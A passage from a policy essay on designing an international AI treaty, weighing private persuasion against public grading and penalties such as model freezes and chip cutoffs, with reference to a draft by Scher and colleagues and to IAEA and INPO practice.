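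This design works well if the state made an honest mistake. If its leaders understood the danger and wanted the model anyway, the meetings only give them time. The developer has already finished training and could release the model while the experts are still talking. Nobody could then recall every copy. Even a treaty that relies on persuasion therefore needs a quick way to freeze the model, and that probably requires the threat of a penalty.

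Under a treaty designed for acculturation, inspectors publish a report in which they lower a state's grade from B to D, while its neighbours keep their Bs. The state's science minister has to explain the grade at the next summit. If the government wants other countries to see it as responsible, it may pass a strict licensing law within months. But it may then leave the licensing office understaffed, so the next report should grade the state on how many assessments the office has carried out.

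Publicity could also backfire. Other governments may admire the new model more than they dislike the breach, in which case the report would advertise what the state had gained. If the inspectors gave a third of the members a D, a government that had kept the rules might conclude that it was unusual in doing so.

### Private review and public grades

The treaty cannot fully promise regulators a private conversation and also grade their country on everything they say in it. If regulators know that admitting a mistake will lower their country's grade, they have a reason to defend the mistake or say nothing.

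Under the draft, inspectors are to keep sensitive information confidential, but the head of the technical body can publish details if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the tension and point out that the IAEA publishes regular reports despite its own confidentiality rules. This shows that one organization can publish reports and still have confidentiality rules, but not that officials speak to it as freely as they would if it published nothing.

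A more serious obstacle is that the draft's technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives. Anything a regulator from another country admitted to the body would therefore reach two powerful governments, both of which might want to use it. The draft allows closed technical meetings during a dispute, but they would not be private in the way persuasion requires.

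A treaty could reduce the conflict by grading only facts that inspectors can establish for themselves, such as whether a state reported the run, admitted inspectors and completed the assessment. Reviewers would keep the discussions secret and would not help decide the grade. Alternatively, the treaty could show grades only to other members, as INPO does with nuclear companies. This would preserve some peer pressure, but citizens could not use the grades to criticize their government, and with so many governments involved, one would probably leak a bad grade.

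The treaty body can also use the three responses to a breach in sequence. It could freeze the model at once, give the state a short time to explain itself in private, publish the facts if the state did not cooperate, and cut off its access to chips if it still refused to have the model assessed. The reverse order would work badly, because officials who had already been publicly embarrassed and lost access to chips would be harder to persuade.

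Such a sequence could also encourage honesty. The draft requires a member that discovers a run above the limit to report it and stop it. If a state automatically lost its chips after every breach, its government would have good reason to ignore this duty. A treaty could spare a state that reported the run before anyone else found out. But a government might then allow a risky run and report it once the developer had what it wanted. To prevent this, the treaty could require the developer to delete the model unless it passed the assessment.

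The deadlines limit what the private stage can achieve. Under the draft, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Such speed makes sense when a developer could release a model at any moment, but it gives regulators little time to reconsider their views, whereas the committee members in Strasbourg had years. The regulators would also know that a penalty was coming if they disagreed, so they might give way without being convinced. Argument would therefore be more useful for working out a remedy than for changing minds, much as it was in the cases Kelley studied.

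Persuasion would have more time to work if the treaty imposed limits later. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario for this, which they don't present as a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and warn each other before large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate and test binding limits. Officials would get to know one another and the subject before they had to threaten anyone, but developers could keep training more powerful models in the meantime.

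All three versions of the example assume a state that the others can punish. Under the draft, the council acts only when its members agree, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, or even an inspection of its own data centre. The draft would still allow the other country to act alone, but bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. The other country would more plausibly respond by no longer keeping to the limit itself. Inspections would therefore matter more than penalties for these two governments, because each would want to know that the other was still keeping to the limit before deciding whether to do the same.
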